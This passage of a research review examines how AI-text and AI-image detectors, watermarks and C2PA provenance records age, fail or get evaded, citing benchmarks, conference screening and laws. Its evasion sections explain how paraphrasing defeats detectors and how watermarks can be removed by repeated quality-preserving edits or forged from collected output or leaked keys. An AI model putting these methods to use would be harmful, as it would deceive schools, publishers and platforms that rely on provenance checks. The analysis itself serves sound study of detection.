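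Rewriting makes detection harder. In the sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 correctly judged the prose of 96.5% of fully AI-written texts but only 81.2% of texts in which a model had written, rewritten or polished a person's ideas. For the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the figure fell from 95.1% to 61.9%. Some of those texts were only very lightly edited, so the drop is probably larger than it would be for complete rewrites. The study has no score for Pangram on this group, so it does not contradict the high miss rates on rewritten abstracts.

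The smaller experiments with other prompts support the same conclusion. With the original two-stage prompt, detectors trained and tested on the same model version had a median TPR of 97.3%. The median fell to 88.1% when the prompt asked the model to rewrite the abstract in academic language, and to 75.9% when it asked for better clarity and coherence. Since the model version was the same in training and testing, these losses came from changing the prompt, as users might, rather than from a new release.

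Text length probably contributed to the gap, because detectors generally have more evidence in a longer text. The abstracts were limited to 250 words, while the documents in Desai and colleagues' collection averaged 751. But length can't account for most of the gap, since the 2026 models in Yuan and colleagues' study missed only 6–13% of fully generated texts that were about as short as the abstracts.

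The difference between Pangram 3.3.2 and 4.1 may also matter, especially for Muse-Glimmer, which was not available when the company released 3.3.2. But an update can't explain everything, because Pangram's misses showed no clear relation to the language models' release dates. The age of the benchmarks is another reason for caution about the 97%. Public datasets contain text only from generators that existed when researchers compiled them, so a detector's developers may have trained on the same models.

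Desai and colleagues tested the detectors on 200 stories that people or models wrote after the detectors' training ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 recent news articles, the general-purpose models agreed with Pangram 4.1 in 93–98% of cases. Because Pangram supplied the labels for the articles, this comparison measures only agreement and would not reveal machine-written text that every detector missed. Running Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon on the Muse-Glimmer abstracts would be a more direct test of whether the newer detectors have closed the gap.

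## Detectors in use: retirements, field results and evasion

Unlike researchers who build a benchmark, schools, conferences and platforms usually don't know which of the items they check were made by a machine, so they have less evidence about whether a detector still works. Some have also abandoned detectors for reasons unrelated to ageing.

### OpenAI's classifier and the universities

OpenAI released a text detector on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, and withdrew it on 20 July. In *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), OpenAI reported that the detector correctly flagged 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones in a "challenge set" of English texts. If 5% of 10,000 school essays were machine-written, those rates would produce 130 correct flags and 855 false ones. The company warned that the detector was very unreliable on texts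 shorter than 1,000 characters and should not be the main basis for a decision. It said it was releasing the tool partly to learn whether imperfect detectors are useful.

In July the company added a note to the announcement, saying it had withdrawn the detector because of its "low rate of accuracy". The note contained no new test results, so the withdrawal is not evidence that accuracy had fallen. The rates published at release were already too poor for judging individual writers. According to the announcement, this detector was much more reliable than the company's previous one on text from recent AI systems, which is a sign that the older product had aged.

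Universities worried more about false accusations. In Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns*, academics warned that accused students would have little means of defending themselves. Unlike a plagiarism checker, an AI detector can't point to a copied source.

Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, in August 2023. Vanderbilt calculated that, at the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022. It also objected that Turnitin gave no detailed explanation of how the detector worked. Neither objection depends on the detector becoming less accurate over time.

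The Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, days after the award, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). A journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of the story. The story's author denies using AI, and the prize had reached no conclusion when the study appeared.

### Screening at scientific conferences

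Scientific publishers and conferences have still kept adopting detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno note that the journal PNAS Nexus lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions. In 2026, the AI conference ICLR relied on senior reviewers to identify papers with careless or undisclosed AI writing, and planned to use detectors to help the reviewers decide where to look.

The position paper track of NeurIPS gave a detector's score much more weight. Its rules allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes to the text. The organisers checked this with Pangram 3.3.2, which divides a paper into windows of about 250–350 words and flags each window that it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI text (NeurIPS, 2026). A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags. Of 969 submissions, 273 scored 100%, a number the organisers found surprisingly high.

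They therefore tested the detector on 159 papers that a similar conference, FAccT, had accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. None scored 50% or higher. This suggests that false alarms are rare, but with a sample this small, the true rate could still be nearly 2%. Human writing may also have changed since 2022.

The detector can flag a large window even if a model wrote only part of it, so the organisers switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The switch also made the detector less sensitive. Ten papers written by ChatGPT had all scored 100% with the large windows, but only seven scored at least 90% with the smaller ones.

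The organisers then combined the scores with other evidence.

| Pangram score | Other evidence | Outcome | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None required | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several single-author submissions or another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or did not declare it | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors supplied evidence | 123 |

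The first three groups make up the 178 rejections (18.4%). Authors in the last group had until 15 June to supply a version history showing that they had developed the paper's substance before using AI. The 178 rejected papers had no ordinary right of appeal, so the organisers were unlikely to find out if the detector was wrong about some of them.

Nakajima and Mizuno point out that a false flag burdens the authors, who must contest it, while a miss burdens the reviewers and editors, who assume that the text reflects its authors' thinking. NeurIPS argues that authors who use AI heavily should carry the burden of proof, because the research community should not have to bear the burden of making finer distinctions. This is reasonable for people who did use AI, but harder on someone who wrote every word and kept no drafts.

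### Images from Community Notes

The best field evidence on how detectors age concerns images. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected 10,866 apparently AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 using Community Notes, the explanations that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. They added an equal number of real images posted with misleading captions, matched by year, and ran existing detectors on the full set without retraining.

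| Detector | TPR, early 2023 | TPR, late 2025 | FPR, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| B-Free | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

RINE and B-Free are specialised detectors, and the other two are general-purpose models that Chrysidis and colleagues asked to label each image as AI or real. All four missed far more of the later images. Their false positive rates stayed fairly stable but were too high for most uses. If 5% of the images on a platform were AI-generated, about 6% of the images RINE flagged would be AI-generated at its late-2025 error rates, and 11% at its early-2023 rates.

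The dates in the table are those of the images, not the detectors. RINE and B-Free both date from 2024, when their developers already knew about the generators of early 2023, so the figures don't measure nearly three years of ageing after release. For B-Free, they suggest something worse, since it missed 58% of the images current in late 2025, when it was about a year old.

### How far to trust the crowd's labels

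Nobody knows for certain who or what made these images. Chrysidis and colleagues sorted them using keywords in the notes and labels from Gemma 3, which was given each post, its note and the image. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels on images and 92% of the "miscaptioned" ones. This shows that the sorting was fairly accurate, but not whether the users who wrote the notes were right. Notes also did not need other users' agreement to be included in the test set, and only about 30% of the posts with AI images had a note on which raters reached a consensus.

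Wrong labels are still an unlikely explanation for the decline. RINE flags about 30.5% of real photographs, so if it still caught 74.7% of AI images, roughly 80% of the late-2025 "AI" images would have to be real photographs to bring its measured rate down to 39.3%.

Some labels may also rely on the kind of model being tested. Gemma 3 helped sort the images and was also one of the models tested, which could have inflated its results. Users sometimes cite a chatbot's verdict as evidence, often by linking to a reply from Grok. But only 9.5% of the notes on AI images named a specific AI system, so chatbot verdicts probably affected few labels.

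The selection of images is a more serious problem. An image enters the collection only if somebody suspects it and writes a note, and the researchers could not include posts that were no longer on X. If the most convincing fakes attract no notes, the detectors' true positive rates on all AI images could be lower than those in the table.

### People's own accuracy

People have become worse at recognising AI images as generators have improved. US adults identify images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, according to Das's data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*. For models released since 2025, the figure is 54%, close to guessing. Community Notes may therefore miss a growing share of AI images, although users can also expose a fake by tracing its source.

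Other tests give single results rather than trends. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) analyses about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports 54% accuracy among 165 people, and those who repeated the test improved little. The 54% matches the Epoch AI figure for recent models, but Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

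Training may help more than practice. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, describes an Australian National University study that taught participants to look for six characteristics of AI-generated faces. Some reached nearly perfect accuracy. The study covers only faces, and developers may eliminate those characteristics from the output of later generators, as they did with the lack of blinking in early fake videos.

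Hany Farid, a professor who builds tools for detecting fakes, said in Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created. This is one specialist's testimony and gives no error rates, but he has little reason to talk down his own work.

### Measuring AI text on the web with imperfect detectors

Someone who wants to know how much of the web is machine-written does not need a correct verdict on every page. If the detector's error rates are known, simple algebra corrects the total:

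estimated AI share = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a detector flags 20% of pages, with a false positive rate of 4.5% and a true positive rate of 72%, the estimated share of AI-generated pages is 23%. But if newer generators have cut the true positive rate to 50% without anyone noticing, the true share is 34%. Estimated trends therefore depend on how the error rates change over time.

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction on 5.1 million web pages from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran two free detectors, an open version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on pages with English text. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% interval: 22.9% to 24.4%).

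They measured false positives on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, treating every flag as a mistake. They had set the open Pangram model's threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% on benchmark texts, but the rate on these old web pages was 4.5% for pages in English only and 28.5% for pages that mixed English with another language. The flags tended to cluster on particular websites, so the detector may have been reacting to page templates rather than to the writing.

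The old pages might have contained some early AI text, so the researchers also ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of them. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 pages in that sample that the open model had flagged. This supports treating the open model's flags as mistakes.

False negatives were harder to measure because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be machine-written. The researchers had to rely on benchmarks, and results varied widely between them. The open Pangram model's true positive rate (TPR) on English text ranged from 66% to 100%. The researchers excluded tests that overlapped with the model's training data. Including them would have raised its overall TPR on fully machine-written English text from 72.5% to 89.9% and made the estimate of AI text about 20% too low.

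The statistical model allows for drift by letting error rates shift after the pre-2022 period, and its intervals include the uncertainty about those rates. It also adjusts for page length, because detectors work better on longer texts and web pages have become longer. Without that adjustment, the share of flagged pages could rise even if the share of AI text did not.

These adjustments can't replace labelled examples from 2026. Much of the evidence on misses comes from RAID, a benchmark whose machine texts mostly come from generators of around 2023, and the examples in languages other than English date from the same period. If detectors miss text from the newest models more often than the statistical model allows for, the true share of AI text is higher than 24%. The narrow interval does not cover every way the assumptions could be wrong.

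### Deliberate evasion

None of the field results so far separates people who were trying to evade detection from people who just used a newer generator. Controlled tests can separate the two, because researchers can run the same detector on a text before and after someone alters it.

Paraphrasing can defeat a detector that relies on the exact choice of words. In 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues trained a language model to paraphrase whole paragraphs and used it on machine-written text. At a false positive rate of 1%, paraphrasing cut the share of texts caught by DetectGPT, a detector based on how predictable a text is, from 70.3% to 4.6%. The paraphrases kept most of the original meaning. The following year the RAID paper tested detectors on texts altered in eleven ways, from misspellings to full paraphrases, and concluded that such changes easily fooled them.

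When the NeurIPS organisers tested Pangram on passages written by GPT-5.5, it still flagged them after minor human edits. The test used only ten source papers, and the edits were meant to represent ordinary use rather than a serious attempt at evasion.

The effect of mixed authorship also depends on the detector. The open Pangram model and Binoculars did almost equally well on fully machine-written English texts from RAID, catching 72.0% and 72.7%. Visokay and colleagues also tried them on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with current language models, which typically supplied about three quarters of the words. The open Pangram model flagged 94.2% of these texts and Binoculars only 34.1%. Unlike Binoculars, the open Pangram model had been trained on examples of AI-edited text. The writers were not trying to avoid detection, so someone determined to do so could probably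 evade both detectors more often.

A developer can respond by retraining the detector on altered texts. OpenAI suggested this in 2023, but said it was unclear whether detectors would have a long-term advantage. Lowd and Meek's spam filters recovered after retraining, though only in tests with disguises they had already seen. A detector retrained on one paraphraser's output may likewise recover against that paraphraser but still fail against another. Commercial rewriting services can also test their output on the latest detectors and change their methods when it gets flagged.

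Krishna and colleagues proposed a different defence, in which the generator's operator keeps a copy of everything the generator writes and searches the copies for text similar in meaning to the text being checked. In their tests, this caught 80–97% of paraphrased texts at an FPR of 1%. The method doesn't depend on writing style, so a new model would not make it obsolete. However, it works only for operators who take part, and storing the text raises privacy concerns.

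### Counting what nobody flagged

An institution that uses a detector can count its flags and may learn about some false ones from appeals, but it doesn't know which machine-made items the detector missed. At NeurIPS, the share of position papers scoring at least 90% with the default windows rose from 11.9% for 2025 submissions to 42.7% for 2026. This is good evidence that authors were using AI more, but it doesn't show how many papers the detector missed in either year, or whether that number was growing.

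The overlap between two detectors' results can give a rough estimate of how many machine-made pages both have missed. Suppose detector A flags 600 pages and detector B flags 500, all of them machine-made, and 300 pages are flagged by both. B has caught half of the pages that A caught. If the detectors miss pages independently, B has probably caught half of all the machine-made pages, so there are about 1,000. Together they have found 800, which leaves about 200 that neither has flagged.

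The method's weak point is its assumption that the two detectors miss texts independently. Visokay and colleagues chose two very different detectors for this reason, but the detectors' misses on RAID were still moderately correlated (0.27), so the method underestimates how many texts both miss. The team left Pangram 4 out of the calculation because its misses were more strongly correlated with those of the open Pangram model (0.43). A rewriting service that defeats both detectors would make the underestimate worse, because its output would hardly appear in the counts.

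Testers can look for misses without assuming independence by submitting items of known origin, as NeurIPS did with its ten ChatGPT papers. But they will find misses only on the generators and disguises they thought to include.

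## Watermarks and signed records of origin

Watermarks and signed records of origin work even if the content is otherwise indistinguishable from human work, so they don't automatically become obsolete when generators improve.

### Counting favoured words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a widely studied text watermark. Before the model picks each token, a program combines the preceding token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, containing a share γ of the tokens, and a red list. The program then adds a bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by e^δ.

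Suppose the bonus δ is 2. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 50%, the bonus raises it to 88%. But if one red token had a probability of 99.9%, the bonus raises the green tokens' combined probability to only 0.7%, so it rarely forces a wrong word.

Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens without using the model. In text without the watermark, a share of about γ will be green by chance. If a passage has *T* tokens and *g* of them are green, the test is

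*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones. If a passage has 130, *z* = 30/7.07, or about 4.2. About one unmarked passage in 75,000 would have that many or more. This figure comes from an exact test, which assumes that each token's colour is independent of the others. The original scheme fixes the size of the green list, which makes the colours slightly dependent, but *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) draws them independently so that the exact test is valid.

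Watermarks are much easier to detect in longer passages. If 65% of the tokens are green, *z* is 1.9 for a passage of 40 tokens and 8.5 for one of 800.

### SynthID

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses words with a tournament instead of a bonus. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude, which it describes in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The article's examples include a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" and could continue with "overcast" or "grey".

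Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. In a simplified tournament with one round, the program draws two candidates using these probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding words to give each word a score of 0 or 1, then picks the candidate with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie.

| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Chance of choosing "overcast" | Chance that the chosen word scores 1 |
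|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Average | | 60% | 62% |

On average, "overcast" appears as often as it would without the watermark. But the chosen words score 1 in 62% of cases instead of 50%, and someone with the key can detect that difference over a long enough passage. Real versions use several rounds. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind found no significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers.

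For images, SynthID adds an invisible pattern to the pixels. This resembles steganography, but the pattern has to survive changes to the image, and keeping its presence secret matters less.

### Signed file histories

C2PA leaves the picture or sound unchanged. The software that makes a file writes a record of facts such as the tool and the date, along with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's content. It signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recalculate the hash, and the check fails if somebody has altered the content or the record. Editing software that supports C2PA can add its own signed entry, so the file accumulates a history.

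A signed record can contain much more detail than a watermark. OpenAI's checking service reports the issuer, the model and the time of creation when it finds a C2PA record.

### Why better generators need not weaken the signal

Most detectors look for differences between human and machine writing, and those differences may shrink. A watermark reader instead checks whether a text contains more green tokens than chance would produce. Even a model that wrote exactly like a person would pick too many of them once its operator added the bonus for green tokens, because the green lists are unrelated to how people write. C2PA depends even less on the generator, since a picture's quality has no effect on whether its signature is valid.

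However, a text watermark is weaker when the model is more certain of its next word. In the tournament example, if "overcast" had a probability of 90%, the chosen word would score 1 in only 54.5% of cases. The excess over chance would fall from 12 percentage points to 4.5, and detecting the watermark with the same confidence would take about seven times as many words. Post-training might make models more certain. Gude and colleagues found that models with instruction training write less varied text, although they did not measure the probabilities of individual words.

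A new type of generator may also require a new way of adding the mark. Diffusion language models do not write strictly from left to right, so the preceding token may not exist yet when the watermarking program needs it to choose a green list. Researchers have adapted the green-list scheme to these models, but an operator who switched to one would need to install the adapted version.

### Editing, conversion and short texts

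In the green-list scheme, replacing a token can affect both its own position and the next, because each token determines the next token's green list. If someone replaces 20% of the tokens at random, about 36% of positions lose their mark. The 200-token passage would then have about 119 green tokens and a *z* of 2.7, below the threshold of about 3.7 for a detector that allows one false alarm in 10,000. An 800-token passage edited the same way would still have a *z* of 5.4.

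*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a simpler variant with one green list for the whole text. Replacing a token then affects only one position, so the edited 200-token passage still has a *z* of 3.4. But an outsider can more easily work out a single list by comparing word frequencies in marked and ordinary text.

Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and gives no figures for anything in between. The mark is also weak in short passages, in code and in factual text, where the model has little choice of words. When Claude only proofreads a document, the words it changes may be too few to carry a detectable mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also notes that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not mark text reliably if a developer changes certain settings that control how randomly it picks words.

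OpenAI warns that compression, cropping and noise can degrade a watermark in an image or audio clip, and that an audio clip may be too short to check. Metadata, such as a C2PA record, is more fragile because a screenshot or a change of file format can remove all of it. OpenAI puts both a watermark and a C2PA record in its images so that the watermark may remain when the record is gone.

### Deliberate removal

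Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously reducing the quality of the output.

Their proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether an altered answer is still good. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and that a series of these changes can reach the whole range of good answers reasonably quickly.

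An attacker can therefore remove a watermark by changing a random part of the answer, keeping the change if the answer is still good, and repeating. After enough changes, the result is effectively a random good answer, almost unrelated to the original wording. Like any unmarked text, it will almost always get past a watermark detector with a low false positive rate. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which watermark the operator used. Zhang and colleagues removed watermarks made by three text schemes, including Kirchenbauer and colleagues', and by image schemes, with only minor loss of quality.

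The second assumption is more questionable. Some requests, such as those for a short program or an exact proof, may have so few good answers, and such different ones, that small changes never turn one into another. This does little to help the operator, because those answers also leave little room for a watermark.

A watermark doesn't have to be strong to be useful. The theorem doesn't rule out watermarks that survive limited editing, and most people will not rewrite a text hundreds of times to remove one. But asking another chatbot for a single full paraphrase could be enough. Anthropic says it is arguable whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable only if a person did the rewriting, since a text rewritten by another model is still AI-generated.

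If the second model adds its own watermark, the rewrite will carry that one instead. Anthropic notes that Claude's translations are watermarked because Claude chooses every word. Someone who wants text without a watermark therefore needs a capable model that doesn't add one. Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, so better models can help people remove watermarks without weakening the watermark signal itself.

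### Forgery and leaked keys

A genuine mark can still lead to a false accusation. A student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it will submit a watermarked text, although the ideas and arguments are the student's own. Anthropic describes a detected mark as a sign that Claude processed the content, not as proof that Claude wrote the original. Anthropic's C2PA records have the same limitation, so a real photograph processed with Claude could carry one.

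An attacker can also forge a watermark by collecting a large amount of a model's output, working out which words the watermark favours in which contexts, and writing new text that favours the same words. A leaked key makes this much easier, and also lets an attacker see exactly which words to replace to remove a watermark.

Anyone can check a C2PA signature with a public key, while the private key stays with the signer. In the text watermarking schemes described here, checking for a watermark requires the same secret key used to create it, so the operator can't safely give the key to every school. Schools can instead send texts to a checking service run by the operator. As of November 2026, Anthropic offered one only in a private preview, for eligible organisations such as regulators, news media and educational institutions.

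Replacing a leaked key only partly solves the problem. The operator must keep testing for the old key to recognise older text, but can no longer trust a match. Every extra key also adds false alarms, as extra detectors did in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests. If each key had a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, a watermark reader that tried 100 keys would wrongly flag about 1% of human-written texts. False alarms also add up when a publisher checks each text with many companies' watermark readers.

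Outsiders have trouble confirming that a watermark is present. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. He asked the model to copy a sentence ending in a number and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark should bias the choice the same way each time a given number appears. The published test detected a watermark that he had added to a small model himself, but ten versions of the test found none in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

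Desyatirikov identified one possible reason. SynthID-Text doesn't mark a word if the same preceding words have already occurred, and an operator could count the user's prompt as part of that history. That would turn off the watermark where the test checks for it.

A redesigned test had the model write out 40-digit numbers that differed only in the last digit. Fable's chance of choosing the preferred fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on that digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two other Claude models that did not yet have watermarks. Under the rules set in advance, the result was still inconclusive, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some numbers more often than others. A model from another company also varied by 59 points, although it had no watermark. However, after Anthropic added watermarks to the two other Claude models, one of them began to vary as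 much as Fable, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation.

An auditor without the key therefore can't yet reliably check whether a company is watermarking its text as promised. This kind of test also doesn't measure how often the company's own detector misses watermarked text or wrongly flags human writing.

### Adoption and legal duties

OpenAI began adding C2PA records to its images in 2024. On 19 May 2026, it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that it would also add SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. It released a public checker that looks for both signals but recognises only OpenAI's own content. If the checker finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive as to whether OpenAI's tools made the image. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio on 31 July and announced on 5 October that it was expanding its provenance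 work to text in the European Union.

European law was a major reason for the move to text. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act, gave older systems four extra months to comply.

When California's AI Transparency Act took effect, it required AI-generated images, video and audio to carry hidden disclosures identifying the generator and the date, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The act does not cover text. It originally applied only to generators with more than one million monthly users, but Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that a new law, SB 1000, removed that threshold and revised several duties.

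| Date | Place | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Providers must mark the output of newly launched systems |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Large providers must put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio |
| 30 September 2026 | California | SB 1000 extends the law to smaller providers |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Deadline for systems launched before August |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms must detect provenance data and show it to users |
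| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of cameras and recorders must support disclosures |

California added the 2027 and 2028 duties through amendments passed in 2025. The platform rule could matter a lot, since a signed record is of little use if a social network deletes it or never displays it. In August 2026, legislators were considering another bill, AB 2713, that would rework this rule.

The EU also has a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the law. The Commission lists 95 signatories to the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. In September 2026 the list did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI or Midjourney. These four companies must still obey the law where it applies to them, but they have not promised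 to follow the code's methods.

### The generators that add no mark

Open-weight models are the hardest to watermark. The text watermarks described here are applied as the model chooses words, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can skip that step. Developers can instead train a model to imitate a watermark, which puts the signal into the weights, but a user could retrain the model and perhaps weaken the signal.

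Marking laws apply to open-weight models only indirectly. The EU's duty applies to providers of AI systems, not to developers who supply only a model, so a company that builds a service on downloaded weights may have to add the mark itself. California's 2025 amendments prohibit websites that offer model weights from knowingly providing a system that lacks the required disclosures, starting in January 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2025). The California rule doesn't apply to text, and it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

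The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that many makers of image tools have little incentive to adopt these signals. It also reports that C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates in early 2026, but membership doesn't show what share of images in circulation carry a readable record.

That share limits what any reader can achieve:

share of machine-made items caught = share from generators that add a mark × share of those whose mark is still readable.

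If 80% of AI-generated essays came from generators that add watermarks, and 75% of those watermarks remained readable, a school that checked for them could catch at most 60% of AI-generated essays. If students who wanted to avoid detection switched to generators without watermarks, and the 80% fell to 40%, the school would catch only 30%. The watermark would still work as well as before, with the same false positive rate.

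Email providers dealt with a similar gap by requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail, but a school can't reject every unmarked essay, because essays that students write themselves have no mark either. Cameras, however, can sign photographs. If most cameras did so and platforms preserved the records, a missing signature could eventually become a reason for suspicion.

A company's watermark reader could therefore outlast many of its models if the company keeps adding the mark and protects the key. The greater risk for schools and platforms is that people switch to generators that add no mark. A single capable open-weight release could cause this.

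## Properties that went with long and short lives

Some detectors failed within months, while others have stayed in service for decades. The table compares thirteen types on eight properties that might explain the difference. The entries are judgements, and the last column mixes several kinds of ending, such as a published break and the removal of a rule.

| Detector type | Relies on a flaw makers want to fix | Relies on a task only people could do | Fits one generator or method | Fresh labels | Evidence outside the content | Secret key | Evaders can test freely | Imposes costs even when it fails | Recorded life |
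|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible flaws, such as missing blinks | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No | Proposed 2018, largely overcome by 2025 |
| Text CAPTCHAs | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Months to 6 years before a break |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2 years before a break; in use after 12 |
| Single spam rules | No | No | Yes | No | Some | No | Yes | Little | Half-life of about 19 months |
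| Maintained spam filters | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Little | Over 20 years |
| Specialised steganalysis tests | Yes | No | Yes | Few needed | No | No | Yes | Yes | About 18 months (chi-square test) |
| Rich models, retrained | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | About 5 years |
| Frozen image classifiers | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No | Often | Little | 2 months to 16 or more |
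| Frozen text classifiers | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No | Often | Little | One release to 23 months or more |
| Maintained text classifiers | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | Often | Little | Still in use |
| General-purpose models as detectors | Partly | No | No | Perhaps | No | No | Yes | Little | Too new to tell |
| Watermark readers | No | No | One operator | Not needed | No | Yes | Varies | Some | Too new to tell |
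| Signed records of origin | No | No | No | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Too new to tell |

### What a detector relies on

A detector that relies on a flaw loses its signal when developers fix the flaw, even if they have never heard of the detector. Missing blinks fit this pattern, and so does steganalysis, where designers of hiding methods deliberately removed the traces that earlier detectors had used. Traces that developers have no reason to remove can last longer. NPR, an image detector, looks for patterns left when a generator enlarges a smaller internal image, a step called upsampling. Viewers seldom notice these patterns, but *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) points out that NPR depends on generators continuing to use this step, so a developer could defeat it by accident. The recognisable style that post-training gives chatbots has also outlasted many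 visual flaws.

Relying on a task that only people can do is risky because general progress in AI can let machines do it too. For example, a network built to read house numbers also solved the hardest text CAPTCHAs. The puzzles in reCAPTCHA v2 failed too, but websites kept using it because it also judged the visitor's history and made attacks more expensive.

A detector that fits one generator closely may learn quirks that other generators lack. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports a comparison in which a classifier that used Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues' 2020 design was trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It classified 97% of images correctly when the fakes came from that model, but only 54–67% when they came from each of seven other generators. One of the seven, GLIDE, is older than Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the failure can't be due only to newer generators being better.

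Text detectors trained on one version of a model do nearly as badly on earlier versions as on later ones. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of model versions, each pair from the same company. Detectors trained on the earlier version caught fewer than half of the later version's rewrites in 47 pairs, and detectors trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites in 41.

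Avoiding generated training images can help. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a network that represents both pictures and text as lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "a real image" from those for "an AI-generated image" gives a direction, and a picture scores higher the further it lies along that direction. The full detector averages many such pairs of descriptions and uses real photographs to correct for file format and other differences. On recent generators it had a mean AUC of 0.963, compared with at most 0.900 for existing detectors. Over all the test sets, it also beat classifiers that used the same network's output but were trained with images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

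However, the network's original training may have included many AI images. The simple two-sentence version had an AUC of only 0.557 with CLIP, an older network, so broad exposure may matter as much as avoiding a close fit. Exposure isn't a complete explanation either. *REALIS* (2026) reports that detectors recognised images from Playground v2.5, which was absent from their training data, more easily than images from several generators they had trained on.

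### Labels and access

Newly labeled examples help a detector only if its developer uses them to update it for new patterns. Spam filters got labels from their users, and steganalysts could make their own. Developers of AI detectors can also generate examples from any model they can use, but these examples don't show how customers disguise text or how human writing is changing.

In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe paying competitors to produce new fakes and submit detectors. On images from generators absent from an older detector snapshot's training data, that snapshot had an AUC of 0.842 and a later one had 0.902. For video, AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.936. The researchers were evaluating their own company's product, and the study doesn't separate the effect of fresh data from other changes between snapshots.

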